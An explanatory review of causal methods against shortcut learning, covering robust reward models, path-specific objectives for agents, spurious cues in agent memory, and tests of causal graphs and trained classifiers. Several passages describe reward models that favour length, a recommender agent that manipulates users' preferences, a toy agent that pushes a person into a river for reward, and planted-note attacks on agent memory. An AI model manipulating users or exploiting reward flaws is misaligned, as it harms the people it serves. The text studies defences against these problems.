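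The team used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits. They trained some reward models to compare two answers directly and others to score each answer separately. With the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and direct comparison, average accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with recombined prompts and 87.8% with CROME. Most of CROME's advantage over recombination came from safety (87.1% against 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% against 87.3%). On difficult chat questions, CROME sometimes did worse. It did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, but its accuracy there was about 20% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a 22% drop for recombination.

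The paper also proves that, in an idealised setting, edits of this kind recover the true weights of the relevant qualities, and that the number of irrelevant features has little influence on the result. The proof assumes that the edits are perfect and that no relevant quality affects an irrelevant feature. Real answers violate the second assumption whenever making them clearer or more complete also makes them longer.

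### When the rewrite changes too much

To measure how strongly an existing reward model responds to an attribute, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, compared its scores for an answer with and without that attribute. They studied how much harm imperfect rewrites do, and found that GPT-4o corrects spelling mistakes even when told to change only the attribute.

To create a case with a known result, the researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A direct comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

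The remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, back to the original attribute. The second rewrite of this review began with a vowel again, had no errors and scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because both contain the corrections. Across the dataset, the double rewrite gave an effect close to zero however many errors the team had added, while the single rewrite's estimate became less accurate as they added more.

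The method is valid if two assumptions hold. Unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the attribute without interacting with it. Spelling corrections probably satisfy the first assumption, but changes in length may violate it if a language model adds facts when it lengthens an answer and drops facts when it shortens one. The double rewrite would then count the value of those facts as an effect of length.

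The double rewrite found much smaller effects of length in leading reward models of the time than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. One of these models had been built to correct another model's biases, including its preference for length. The double rewrite showed that the corrected model had improved less than it seemed and may have started to penalise complexity. A designer relying on the simple comparison could therefore have tried to correct a bias that was mostly absent.

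The same problem affects training. An original answer and its rewrite differ in both the intended attribute and the rewriting model's habits, so a reward model trained on such pairs can learn either. Two rewrites by the same model share most of these habits, so they should make cleaner training pairs.

### Successors and repeat trials

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the network's internal representation into two parts to isolate the genuine signal. One part predicts preferences, and adversarial training removes anything that predicts the reward from the other.

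*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a decoder can reconstruct the prompt from the answer. Its causal graph divides the causes of an answer into the intention behind the prompt and artifacts independent of that intention. If four answers to one prompt differ in style, what they share should mostly reflect the intention. The decoder, trained on such answers, ranked the original above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It ranked chosen answers above rejected ones in only 48.7% of cases, about chance, so relevance to the prompt seldom determines which of two real answers is chosen.

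Adding the decoder's error to the training loss raised the nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. Lu and colleagues also compared long and short rewrites of the same answers. The ordinary reward model scored the short version higher in only 24.6% of pairs, and the new model did so in 48.0%, close to an even split. The new model did slightly worse on safety (88.2% against 89.7%). Lu and colleagues explain that the right response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which looks irrelevant to the prompt. They switch the extra term off in extreme cases, but this only partly solves the problem.

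Srivastava's and Lu's teams both retrained the recombination method as a baseline for their own methods. Their results are the closest to an independent check, although the teams are competitors. The table shows how many percentage points the method gained or lost on RewardBench compared with ordinary training, with all results using the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Who trained it | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
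|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | −1.3 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, direct comparison | −0.8 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, separate scores | −0.1 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 | +4.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | +0.8 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 | +1.3 |

The average score rose in every trial, but difficult chat questions were the only category that improved consistently. Safety and reasoning scores rose in some trials and fell in others. The teams used different training data, and Lu's team had to adapt the method because their type of reward model has no natural way to handle ties.

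The losses on safety may come from the labelling rules. Under these rules, an answer that fits the prompt is always ranked above one that does not, even if the first explains how to make a weapon and the second is a harmless recipe. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected answer is still acceptable for its own prompt. This assumption is reasonable for most questions but false for many examples in safety data, where raters rejected the answer because it was harmful.

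### Agents that act through a forbidden path

A reward model only scores text, but an agent's actions change the world it gets its reward from. A system that recommends articles can earn more clicks by learning what its users like, or by making their tastes more predictable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) draws this as a graph with the path recommendation → user's opinions → clicks. Because recommendations will always influence opinions to some extent, the paper proposes changing the system's objective so that the influenced opinions no longer count.

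In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this idea into a general method using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for the agent's decisions and reward. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path leads from its action through that variable to the reward. The designer marks a part of the world as "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what state of it would be good, as with a person's political beliefs.

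Let Z(a) be the delicate state that results from action a. An ordinary agent maximises U(a, Z(a)), its total reward. The new objective is U(a, Z(ā)), where ā is a default action. The designer computes it in four steps:

1. Choose a default, for example the behaviour of a simple policy that everyone trusts.
2. Predict how the delicate state would develop under the default.
3. For each action the agent might take, compute the reward as if the delicate state had developed in that way, while everything else responds to the action.
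4. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest result.

The action no longer affects the reward through the delicate state, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating that state. Path-specific fairness, described earlier, uses the same method. If the default is too hard to simulate, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or hold it at its current value.

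In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed in the agent's calculation, the agent sees no benefit in pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for another reason, including a random slip by the agent, the agent will use the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to its surroundings without having planned the accident.

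Another test of the method used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users were assumed to become more interested in whatever they saw. All three ways of setting the baseline slowed the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But preferences still drifted, and they did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences does not prevent accurate recommendations from changing them as a side effect.

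The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is "stable", that is, if an agent with no interest in changing it is unlikely to damage it by accident. For example, if the articles that interest a person most also happen to radicalise them, an agent with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still do so. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove, and that several earlier proposals depend on it without acknowledging it.

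The designer also has to decide how to divide the world into variables, observe the delicate ones at least in part, and choose, on moral grounds, which ones to protect. Over more than one time step, the designer cannot learn the required effects from experiments, because the same intermediate variable transmits both permitted and forbidden influence, and so needs a simulator or further assumptions.

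*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against blocking the path. People often consent to changes in their preferences, as when someone asks a music service to help them get into jazz. The paper proposes that systems learn what people want their preferences to be. A designer who did this would have to judge which changes to allow for each user instead of banning the path outright, which requires the kind of specification that Farquhar and colleagues wanted to avoid.

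### Shortcuts in an agent's memory

Many agents built on language models store notes about past tasks and look them up later. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines how spurious associations enter these notes. Without stored notes, a misleading cue disappears when the conversation ends. Once the cue is in memory, it can affect later decisions, and an agent that acts on it writes the result back as new evidence.

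The paper gives an example from simulated household tasks. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves old notes that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The type of task is a common cause of both, so the agent can learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved note mentions one, whatever the task.

The team built a graph from records of agents at work to find such cases. The nodes are the queries, memory contents, reasoning and responses at each step. Time order and recorded actions determine the arrows. The program then searches for pairs of variables that are associated without a directed path between them, and attributes each association to a recorded common cause, an unrecorded common cause or a collider. A collider arises, for example, if the agent stores notes only from successful attempts. Attributions to an unrecorded common cause are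 the least certain, because a real effect missing from the graph would look the same.

The team tested four memory systems on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. Memory improved accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it also made agents rely much more on spurious patterns when these were present, because a system that is good at retrieving related notes is equally good at retrieving misleading ones.

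The remedy, CAMEL, works on the vectors that represent the notes. When the agent stores a note, CAMEL subtracts the average vector of the notes written in the same step, because what those notes share probably reflects the situation rather than their content. It also selects notes for storage by novelty, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded, which removes the collider. At retrieval, it lowers the ranking of any note whose relevance depends on features that vary mainly between steps. The table shows results for two memory systems with Llama 4. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the agent's reasoning followed the spurious pattern.

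| Memory system and task | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, household tasks | 83.4 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 34.2 |
| The same with CAMEL | 91.0 | 22.9 | 38.3 | 15.8 |
| AriGraph, online shopping | 67.4 | 48.3 | 81.7 | 42.6 |
| The same with CAMEL | 75.0 | 29.3 | 62.4 | 24.2 |

CAMEL also improved accuracy and needs no extra calls to the language model, but much of the problem remains, especially where nobody recorded the common cause. The subtraction could also remove useful content if all the notes from one step share it. In attacks with planted notes, accuracy fell but stayed above that of an agent without memory. The most damaging attack on one system spread the misleading evidence over many steps, so no single step's average contained enough of it to subtract.

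## Testing the graph and the trained model

A designer can follow every step so far and still get a model that uses the hospital's marker, either because the graph was wrong or because training did not enforce what the graph required. These faults need separate checks. The first compares the graph with data and does not involve a model, and the second compares the model's behaviour with the graph.

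### Independences to test

If a graph has no arrow between two variables, they should be independent once the right set of other variables is known. The X-ray graph has five variables, which form ten pairs. Arrows connect five of these pairs, and d-separation gives an independence for each of the other five.

| Pair without an arrow | Implied independence | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and marker | X* ⊥ V given Y | Among patients with the same diagnosis, opacities are equally common under either marker |
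| Opacity and hospital | X* ⊥ H given Y | Among patients with the same diagnosis, opacities are equally common at every hospital |
| Diagnosis and marker | Y ⊥ V given H | Within one hospital, the marker gives no information about who is ill |
| Image and hospital | X ⊥ H given X* and V | Apart from the opacity and the marker, the image gives no clue to the hospital |
| Image and diagnosis | X ⊥ Y given X* and V | Apart from the opacity and the marker, the image gives no clue to the diagnosis |

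The fourth row is false for real X-rays, because Zech and colleagues could identify the source from most regions of the image. So either the graph needs an arrow H → X, or V has to stand for every trace a hospital leaves on an image.

The conditional penalty relies on the first row. Testing it requires a record of X*, which is not a column in the data, but radiologists who cannot see the markers could record the opacities in a sample of images. The designer then compares how common opacities are under the two markers within each diagnosis. Suppose the sample contains 450 ill patients with the high-pneumonia marker and 50 with the other marker, and that opacities appear in 378 (84%) of the first group and 32 (64%) of the second. If the graph were right, the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 percentage points, and a gap of at least 20 points would arise by chance about once in 2,000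 samples.

This failure concerns a single pair of variables, so the designer knows which part of the graph to check. The obvious explanations are the two discussed earlier, a missing arrow H → X* and an archive that selected images by quality. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) contrasts local tests like this one with global measures of fit.

Errors in the labels can also produce the gap, even if the graph of the disease itself is correct. If 10% of the diagnoses were wrong at random, an opacity would appear in 79% of the patients recorded as ill at the high-pneumonia hospital but only 50% of those at the other, where half of the recorded cases would be healthy people. The designer should therefore confirm a sample of the diagnoses by other means before adding an arrow.

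*Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (2023) gives an example of such a repair. The team drew a graph of software development from the literature, found a dependence in the data between the variables Age and Communication, and added an arrow from Age to Communication. A test can reveal that a connection is missing, but choosing its direction takes other knowledge. A method by Ankan and Textor, summarised in *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), uses independence tests to find pairs of variables with a missing or superfluous arrow, and an expert then decides what to change.

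Larger graphs require many tests, and some will fail by chance. *Environmental Noise Exposure and Sleep Habits among Children* reports 165 tests, of which four had p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 and none had a lower one. About eight would be expected below 0.05 even if every independence held, so the team reasonably kept its graphs.

### Errors that the tests miss

A graph can pass every independence test and still be wrong, because different graphs can imply the same independences. Such graphs are called equivalent, and *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies* (2013) describes this relation. Equivalent graphs connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. In the X-ray graph, reversing H → Y would mean that illness determines which hospital a patient goes to. This neither creates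 nor removes a collider, so no independence test can distinguish the two graphs. Reversing Y → X* as well gives X* → Y → H → V, which is also equivalent but turns diagnosis into a causal task.

All three graphs imply X* ⊥ V given Y, so this ambiguity does not affect the choice of penalty. However, whether P(Y | X*) should stay the same under a shift depends on the causal direction between the signal and the label, which we can determine only by knowing how the labels were produced.

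When a common cause is hidden, some of the graph's implications can no longer be tested. If the archive had deleted the hospital names, only the first and last rows of the table would remain testable. The association between marker and diagnosis could then come from a hidden common cause or from an arrow in either direction. *Refining the Allostatic Self-Efficacy Theory of Fatigue and Depression Using Causal Inference* lists these three explanations for any dependence. As the table by Kaur and colleagues showed, the distinction between them affects the choice of penalty only in causal tasks.

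Skipping the tests that involve hidden variables is also unsafe. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a graph that implies 35,787 independences when every variable is recorded, all covered by eleven tests. With three variables hidden, none of the eleven can be run as it stands. Removing the hidden variables from the tests makes two of them usable, but data from a completely different graph could pass both. The paper's algorithm finds the five tests that cover all 753 independences among the recorded variables.

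Weak effects are hard to detect. For a correlation of size r, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3,

where artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is almost equal to r when r is small. A correlation of 0.2 takes about 190 cases, 0.1 takes about 780, and 0.05 takes about 3,100. With 1,000 cases, the test would miss a correlation of 0.05 about two times in three. With a million cases, it would reject a graph over dependences too small to matter. It is therefore better to report the size of each dependence with an interval, as *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* does with regression coefficients. A narrow interval around zero supports leaving out the arrow, while a wide one means that the data can't settle the question.

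### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

Even a correct graph will fail some tests on real data, because no general-purpose independence test keeps its false-alarm rate at the stated level for every distribution. In simulations by Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, up to 20% of a true graph's implied independences appeared to fail in some settings, even after standard corrections for multiple testing. To judge how many failures are too many, they compare the graph with random relabellings of its nodes:

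1. Test each variable for independence from its non-descendants, given its direct causes, and count the failures.
2. Shuffle the names of the variables while keeping the pattern of arrows. The shuffled graph implies the same number of independences, of the same complexity.
3. Count its failures on the same data, and repeat with many shuffles.
4. Compute the share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the original. If this share exceeds 5%, say, the graph is not significantly better than random.
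5. Compute the share of shuffled graphs that are equivalent to the original. If this share is also above 5%, the graph is too unspecific for the test, and step 4 cannot count against it.

The X-ray graph without the image shows why step 5 is necessary. Its four variables form a line (marker – hospital – diagnosis – opacity) and can be ordered in 24 ways. Two of these orders, the original and its reverse, imply the same independences. Two of 24 orders is 8%, so the test cannot falsify this graph at the 5% level, whatever the data.

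Eulig and colleagues applied the test to three accepted graphs.

| Graph | Variables | Observations | Implied independences that failed | Share of shuffled graphs that did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signals in human immune cells | 11 | 853 | 8% | 3.1% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 398 | 50% | 0.0% |
| Delays in a cloud application | 39 | 432 | 22% | 0.0% |

All three graphs were better than random. Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts with partial knowledge by scrambling parts of these graphs. On average, the test falsified graphs from simulated experts who knew the connections among 80% of the variables or fewer. Real experts' mistakes may follow different patterns.

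The car graph beat random graphs even though half of its implied independences failed, so beating them is only weak evidence that a graph is right. A designer who wants to use a conditional penalty needs X* to be independent of V given Y, and that independence still has to be tested even if the graph does well overall.

In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) test the stronger hypothesis that a graph is the true one. A single unusual event can be enough to reject it, because weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a service in a cloud application has a delay that occurs once in 10,000 observations, while the only service that affects it according to the graph has a delay that occurs once in ten. If the graph is correct and the fault did not start in the first service, the probability of such a large jump in rarity is roughly 1 in 1,000.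 With 20 such services to check, the chance of at least one jump of this size is about 2%, which is low enough to reject the graph at the 5% level.

On data from a cloud application, Eulig's test again found the service graph better than random, but the outlier tests rejected it for almost all anomalies under heavy traffic. They rejected the known graph of the Causal Chamber, a laboratory device, no more often than chance would explain. The service graph therefore seems informative but incomplete. However, the version of the outlier tests that Orchard and colleagues used on these data assumes that at most one path connects any two variables, and a violation of this assumption could also cause rejections.

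### Editing the nuisance attribute

Once the graph passes these tests, the designer can check the model against it. The most direct check is to change only V in an input and compare the predictions. In the X-ray example, swapping the marker on an image with an opacity would change the best training-set predictor's output from 97% to 31%. The output of a model that uses only X* would stay the same. This check also detects the model that uses a different lung for each marker, which passes every test based on averages.

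An association in the training data does not prove that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for such use on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the word "never" is a sign of contradiction. A language model proposed cues that might serve as shortcuts, and the team kept ten that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A second language model removed each cue from sample texts while preserving the relation between the sentences, and a third checked the result. The team counted a cue as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowered the probability that the tested model gave to the associated label. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa, a similar network trained on the same task, on six. On sentiment classification, the procedure found no cue that the model used, and training against the suspected cues did not help. The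 editing model removed several cues at once if a text contained them, so part of the effect credited to one cue may come from another.

Edits to images are harder to control. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) shows edits that changed hair colour, gender and makeup together, so any of the three could have caused a change in the prediction. Tiny changes to pixels can also reverse a prediction without showing anything about the concepts the model uses, so *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends edits that are small but visible and ideally change only one concept.

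Control edits show how much of the effect comes from the editing itself. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the software redraws the same region with its existing content, or makes the whole image slightly brighter or blurrier, and editing a suspected shortcut must have a larger effect than these control edits. An edit can pass this test and still be unreliable because it changes other features too. One edit, which put a man in the picture, passed the statistical test, but the team discarded it because 11 of 33 edited images also showed a different hair colour or a different person.

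*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies the idea to classifiers for fluid around the lungs. The team trained them with ten different strengths of association between the disease and the view from which the X-ray was taken. Editing the view in the images revealed shortcuts that measuring accuracy did not. The team also trained some classifiers on edited images and audited these with a different image generator, because a classifier could otherwise have passed the audit by learning patterns specific to the generator that produced its training images.

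If the prediction changes and the controls do not explain the change, the model depends on V. If the prediction stays the same, the model does not depend on the part of V that the edit changed. A model unaffected by the marker swap may still recognise the hospital from the rest of the image.

### Checks on held-out data

When no reliable edit is available, the designer can group held-out cases by label and attribute. Suppose a model is right in 88% of cases where marker and diagnosis agree, and in 60% of cases where they conflict. If the two diagnoses stay equally common and the marker is equally reliable for both, its accuracy when they agree in a share a of cases is

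88% × a + 60% × (1 − a).

This gives an accuracy of 85% at the training hospitals (where a is 0.9), 74% where the marker is uninformative, and 63% where the association is reversed. Test sets with varied associations, like those used for the penalised text models, show directly how accuracy changes with a. The model is more accurate than one that uses only X* when a is above 0.71.

The estimate for conflicting cases is usually the least precise because there are few of them. Of 1,000 held-out images, only 100 would conflict, and the 95% interval around the 60% would run from about 50% to 70%. The calculation also covers only changes in how V relates to Y, not other changes such as a new scanner. A gap between groups does not prove that the model uses V, since one hospital's patients may be harder to diagnose.

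Measuring the dependence between predictions and V on held-out data, using the comparison that the graph calls for, has the same ambiguity. An effect missing from the graph, such as H → X*, can produce a dependence even if the model ignores V. Testing recorded opacities against the marker does not involve the model, so it helps to tell a faulty graph from a faulty model. If there is no sign of dependence, the power calculation shows how large a dependence the test could have missed.

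### Importance measures

Importance measures estimate how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. A common method shuffles one input's values and records how much accuracy drops. In the X-ray example, shuffling the marker lowers the accuracy of the best training-set predictor from 90% to 50%, while shuffling the opacity has no effect. For a model that uses only the opacity, shuffling the opacity lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%. The measure shows that each model depends heavily on one input, but only the graph shows that the marker is a shortcut.

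*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) measured this problem in simulated traffic. A method that flagged every object with a strong influence on the planned route found most of the spurious ones, but only 34% of the objects it flagged were spurious. Many of the others were vehicles cutting into the lane, which should influence the route.

Low importance scores can mislead too. If two columns carry nearly the same information, a model can make up for the loss of one with the other, so both may look unimportant. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) acknowledges that looking for cases with unusual importance scores can miss a shortcut the model uses in most cases, because those cases do not look unusual.

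In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) try to separate causal from spurious features in a trained model without using a causal graph. They choose one environment as a reference. In each of the others, they replace a feature's values with values from the reference and record the average change in the model's output. The feature's score is the variance of these changes across environments divided by the square of their mean. For example, changes of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of zero, which marks the feature as causal, while changes of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.25, which marks it as spurious.

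The method relies on causal features having the same distribution in every environment and spurious ones shifting. It needs at least three environments, and it fails if the shifts are weak or all equally far from the reference. In a linear model, the weight on the feature cancels out of the score, so the score measures how unevenly the feature's distribution shifts. An opacity that is more common at one hospital because more of its patients are ill could therefore look spurious.

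The results on real data are weak. On the bike-rental records, the best versions had a precision of 0.75 among the seven features they ranked as most causal. But Vlontzos and colleagues counted eight of the twelve features as causal, so random choice would average 0.67. On the wine data, precision was between 0.50 and 0.57, while random choice would average 0.55. They also list temperature as a cause of bike rentals, although it varied by several degrees between their environments, which violates the method's main assumption.

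### Combining the results

No single check separates a faulty graph from a faulty model, but the combination of results often narrows down the cause.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| X* depends on V among cases with the same label | A missing arrow, errors in the labels, or sample selection | Confirm a sample of labels, and find out how cases entered the data |
| The graph is no better than its shuffled versions | Many wrong arrows, or hidden common causes | Test separately the independences that training will enforce |
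| Predictions change when only V is edited | The model uses V | Compare with null edits, and look for other changes in the edited inputs |
| Predictions survive the edit but depend on V among cases with the same label | V leaves other traces in the input, or the graph lacks an arrow | Edit the other traces, and test X* against V |
| Accuracy is much lower where V and Y conflict | The model uses V, or these cases are harder | Edit V in these cases, and compare how severe they are |
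| Every check passes, but the model fails at a new site | A mechanism changed that nobody had marked | Compare the inputs and labels at the two sites |

### Choosing among trained models

A graph can also help a designer choose between models that are already trained. Networks with the same design and training data can have similar validation errors and still differ under distribution shift, because training starts from random weights. Kyono and van der Schaar (2019), in *Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge*, rank such networks by how well their predictions fit the graph:

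1. Set aside a part of the data that plays no role in training.
2. Replace the true labels in it with a network's predictions.
3. Measure how well the graph explains the altered table, using the likelihood of the data under the graph.
4. Add the network's prediction error, weighting the two parts, and choose the network with the best total.

The researchers trained 100 networks at a time on simulated data from random graphs with 4 to 64 variables, then shifted at least one variable in the test data. The 10% of networks with the best combined score had a lower error on the shifted data than the 10% with the lowest ordinary error. Selecting networks by the combined score also gave better results on four public datasets, where the test cases had more extreme values of one variable than any in training. The researchers also trained networks on data from one clinical study to predict the survival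 of heart-failure patients, then tested them on other studies from a collection of 30. The combined score again led to better results.

The method can only choose from the networks that training produces, so if all 100 rely on the hospital's marker, the one it chooses will too. It also suits only causal tasks, because Kyono and van der Schaar remove every arrow that leaves the label before they compute the score. In the X-ray example, the score would therefore penalize any network that uses the opacity. The two-step selection by Makar and colleagues fits anti-causal tasks better.

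The choice of network also depends on the quality of the graph. When some true arrows were missing, choosing networks by the score still gave better results than choosing by prediction error alone. When the team added false arrows into the label or reversed true ones, the chosen networks did worse on shifted data, and their performance fell further as the number of wrong arrows grew.

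## Working with a graph that may be wrong

Designers usually have to train a model before they have settled every arrow in the graph, and a graph can pass all the available tests and still contain errors. Some errors lower accuracy by a few points, while others cause training to encourage the reliance on spurious paths that the designer wanted to prevent.

### A reversed arrow between label and input

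In the X-ray example, pneumonia causes the opacity, so the graph contains the path X* ← Y ← H → V. A designer might draw X* → Y instead, reasoning that the model reads the image to reach a diagnosis. This makes the diagnosis, Y, a collider on the path X* → Y ← H → V. The graph then describes a causal task with confounding and implies the condition f(X) ⊥ V, but the correct condition is f(X) ⊥ V | Y. The wrong condition requires the model to classify the same share of patients as ill under either marker.

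As mentioned earlier, the best predictor that obeys this condition exactly is right in about 57% of training cases. The figure follows in four steps:

1. Under the high-pneumonia marker, 74% of patients have an opacity, and 72 of every 74 of them are ill. Calling these patients ill raises accuracy.
2. Under the other marker, 26% of patients have an opacity, and only 8 of every 26 are ill. Calling anyone ill there lowers accuracy, and it does the least harm for patients with an opacity.
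3. The two shares must be equal. One of the best choices is 26%, which means calling ill every patient with an opacity under the low-pneumonia marker, but only 26/74, or 35%, of those under the high-pneumonia marker.
4. This predictor is right for 80% of patients under the low-pneumonia marker and 35% under the other, or about 57% overall.

A predictor that satisfies the condition therefore scores 23 points lower than one that uses the opacity alone. It also still uses the marker, because it gives an opacity less weight at the hospital where pneumonia is common.

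| Agreement between marker and diagnosis | No penalty | Wrong condition | Opacity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 90% | 57% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 83% | 80% |

The wrong condition makes the model overcorrect, which happens to help where the association is reversed. The model does better than one trained without a penalty when agreement is below about 65%, much as models trained with the wrong penalties did on Kaur and colleagues' photographs of toys.

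This mistake is fairly easy to detect if someone records the opacities in a sample of images. The wrong graph implies that opacities are equally common under both markers, but the true shares are 74% and 26%.

Treating a causal task as anti-causal can be just as harmful. In the earlier shop example, a review gets many votes if its topic is useful or it reviews a book, and only book reviews are positive. A predictor that uses only the topic must give every review the same answer to satisfy f(X) ⊥ V | Y. But one that also uses sentiment can satisfy the condition and get every review right, because a prediction that always equals the label cannot vary once the label is known.

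### Missing, mismeasured and mislabelled attributes

Training does not stop a model from relying on a nuisance attribute that nobody listed. Suppose technicians X-ray sick patients lying down more often than healthy ones, so that posture agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of training cases. Suppose also that posture is independent of the marker and the opacity given the diagnosis. A model that predicts from posture alone then fully satisfies the condition for the marker. In the training data, posture also predicts the diagnosis better than the opacity does, so the best predictor that ignores the marker relies on posture instead. At a hospital that X-rays everyone standing up, this model classifies every patient as healthy.

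Enforcing the condition for a listed attribute can also stop a model from using an unlisted one if both have the same source. Suppose hospitals differ in the brightness of their images as well as in their markers. A model that uses brightness to recognise the hospital then violates the condition for the marker, because the marker also identifies the hospital.

Errors in the records of a listed attribute make the training less effective. If 20% of the marker entries are wrong at random, the marker-following model labels 97% of pneumonia patients as ill when their recorded marker is the one linked to high pneumonia rates, and 69% when it is the other marker. With correct records, the figures would be 100% and 0%. The errors reduce the conditional penalty on this model from 2 to 0.16, so the designer would need a penalty weight about 13 times as large to get the same effect.

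Reweighting is harmed more. The recorded marker agrees with the diagnosis in 74% of cases, and weights based on it lower this to 50%. But the true marker, which the model sees, still agrees with the diagnosis in 83% of the weighted cases, compared with 80% for the opacity, so the best predictor on the weighted data still uses the marker. Testing on weighted held-out data would not reveal the problem, because a model that uses the marker scores higher there too.

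If the designer marks a real signal as a nuisance, the model's accuracy will be consistent across hospitals but lower than it could be. Suppose X-rays can show three signs of pneumonia, and the presence or absence of each matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases, independently of the others given the diagnosis. A majority vote of the three is right in 89.6% of cases (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With only two of the signs, the best predictor is right in 80%. Comparing hospitals won't reveal the mistake, because the model loses the same amount, about ten percentage points, at all of them. To find it, the designer would have to train a second model without the penalty and compare the two at a new site.

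### A mechanism wrongly assumed to be fixed

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, use a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. The label is the sum of the causes plus noise, each symptom is the label plus noise, and every noise term has a variance of 1. The mechanism behind one symptom differs between the training population and the new one, for instance because of different skin tones, and this adds t to the symptom's value. The mean squared errors in the new population are:

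- 1 for a predictor that uses only the causes;
- 1/2 for one that also uses the unchanged symptom;
- 1/3 + t²/9 for one that uses everything.

A designer who wrongly assumes that both symptoms have fixed mechanisms will choose the last predictor. It is the best of the three when t is below about 1.2, but its error keeps growing with t. At t = 6 the error is 4.3, almost nine times that of the best stable predictor. The opposite mistake is to treat the unchanged symptom as unreliable too and use only the causes. This doubles the error from 1/2 to 1, but the error stays at 1 however large the shift. A designer who is unsure about a mechanism and expects large shifts is therefore safer marking that mechanism as liable to change.

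### How reliable experts and language models are

Even a careful expert is unlikely to get a whole graph right. A graph with 12 variables has 66 pairs. If an expert judges each pair correctly with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct graph is 0.9⁶⁶, or about one in a thousand. At 99% per pair, it is about one in two. Two experts who are each 90% reliable about whether a pair is connected, and who err independently, would disagree on about 12 of the 66 pairs.

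Disagreements about the graph show the designer which parts to check. The conflicting treatments of law-school test scores described earlier are a published example. Agreement is weaker evidence that the graph is right, because people trained in the same field may share the same mistakes.

Language models are a cheap alternative to experts, and several research groups have used them to propose arrows for causal graphs. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which human experts were biased and inconsistent. It also reports that language models often produced invalid graphs, gave different answers when the prompt changed, and did worse on complex problems and unfamiliar subjects. Their confidence estimates were unreliable, so a designer can't count on removing the wrong arrows by discarding those with low confidence.

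Test results for language models are hard to interpret because the standard test graphs appear in textbooks and papers that the models may have seen in training. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (January 2026) checked for this directly by giving a small language model, GPT-5 nano, only the names of five published networks and asking for their arrows. The model reproduced the Asia network, a textbook example about lung disease, except that it left out a variable that stands for "tuberculosis or lung cancer" and connected that variable's neighbours directly. The paper reports little or no memorisation of the other four networks. Larger models may have memorised more of them.

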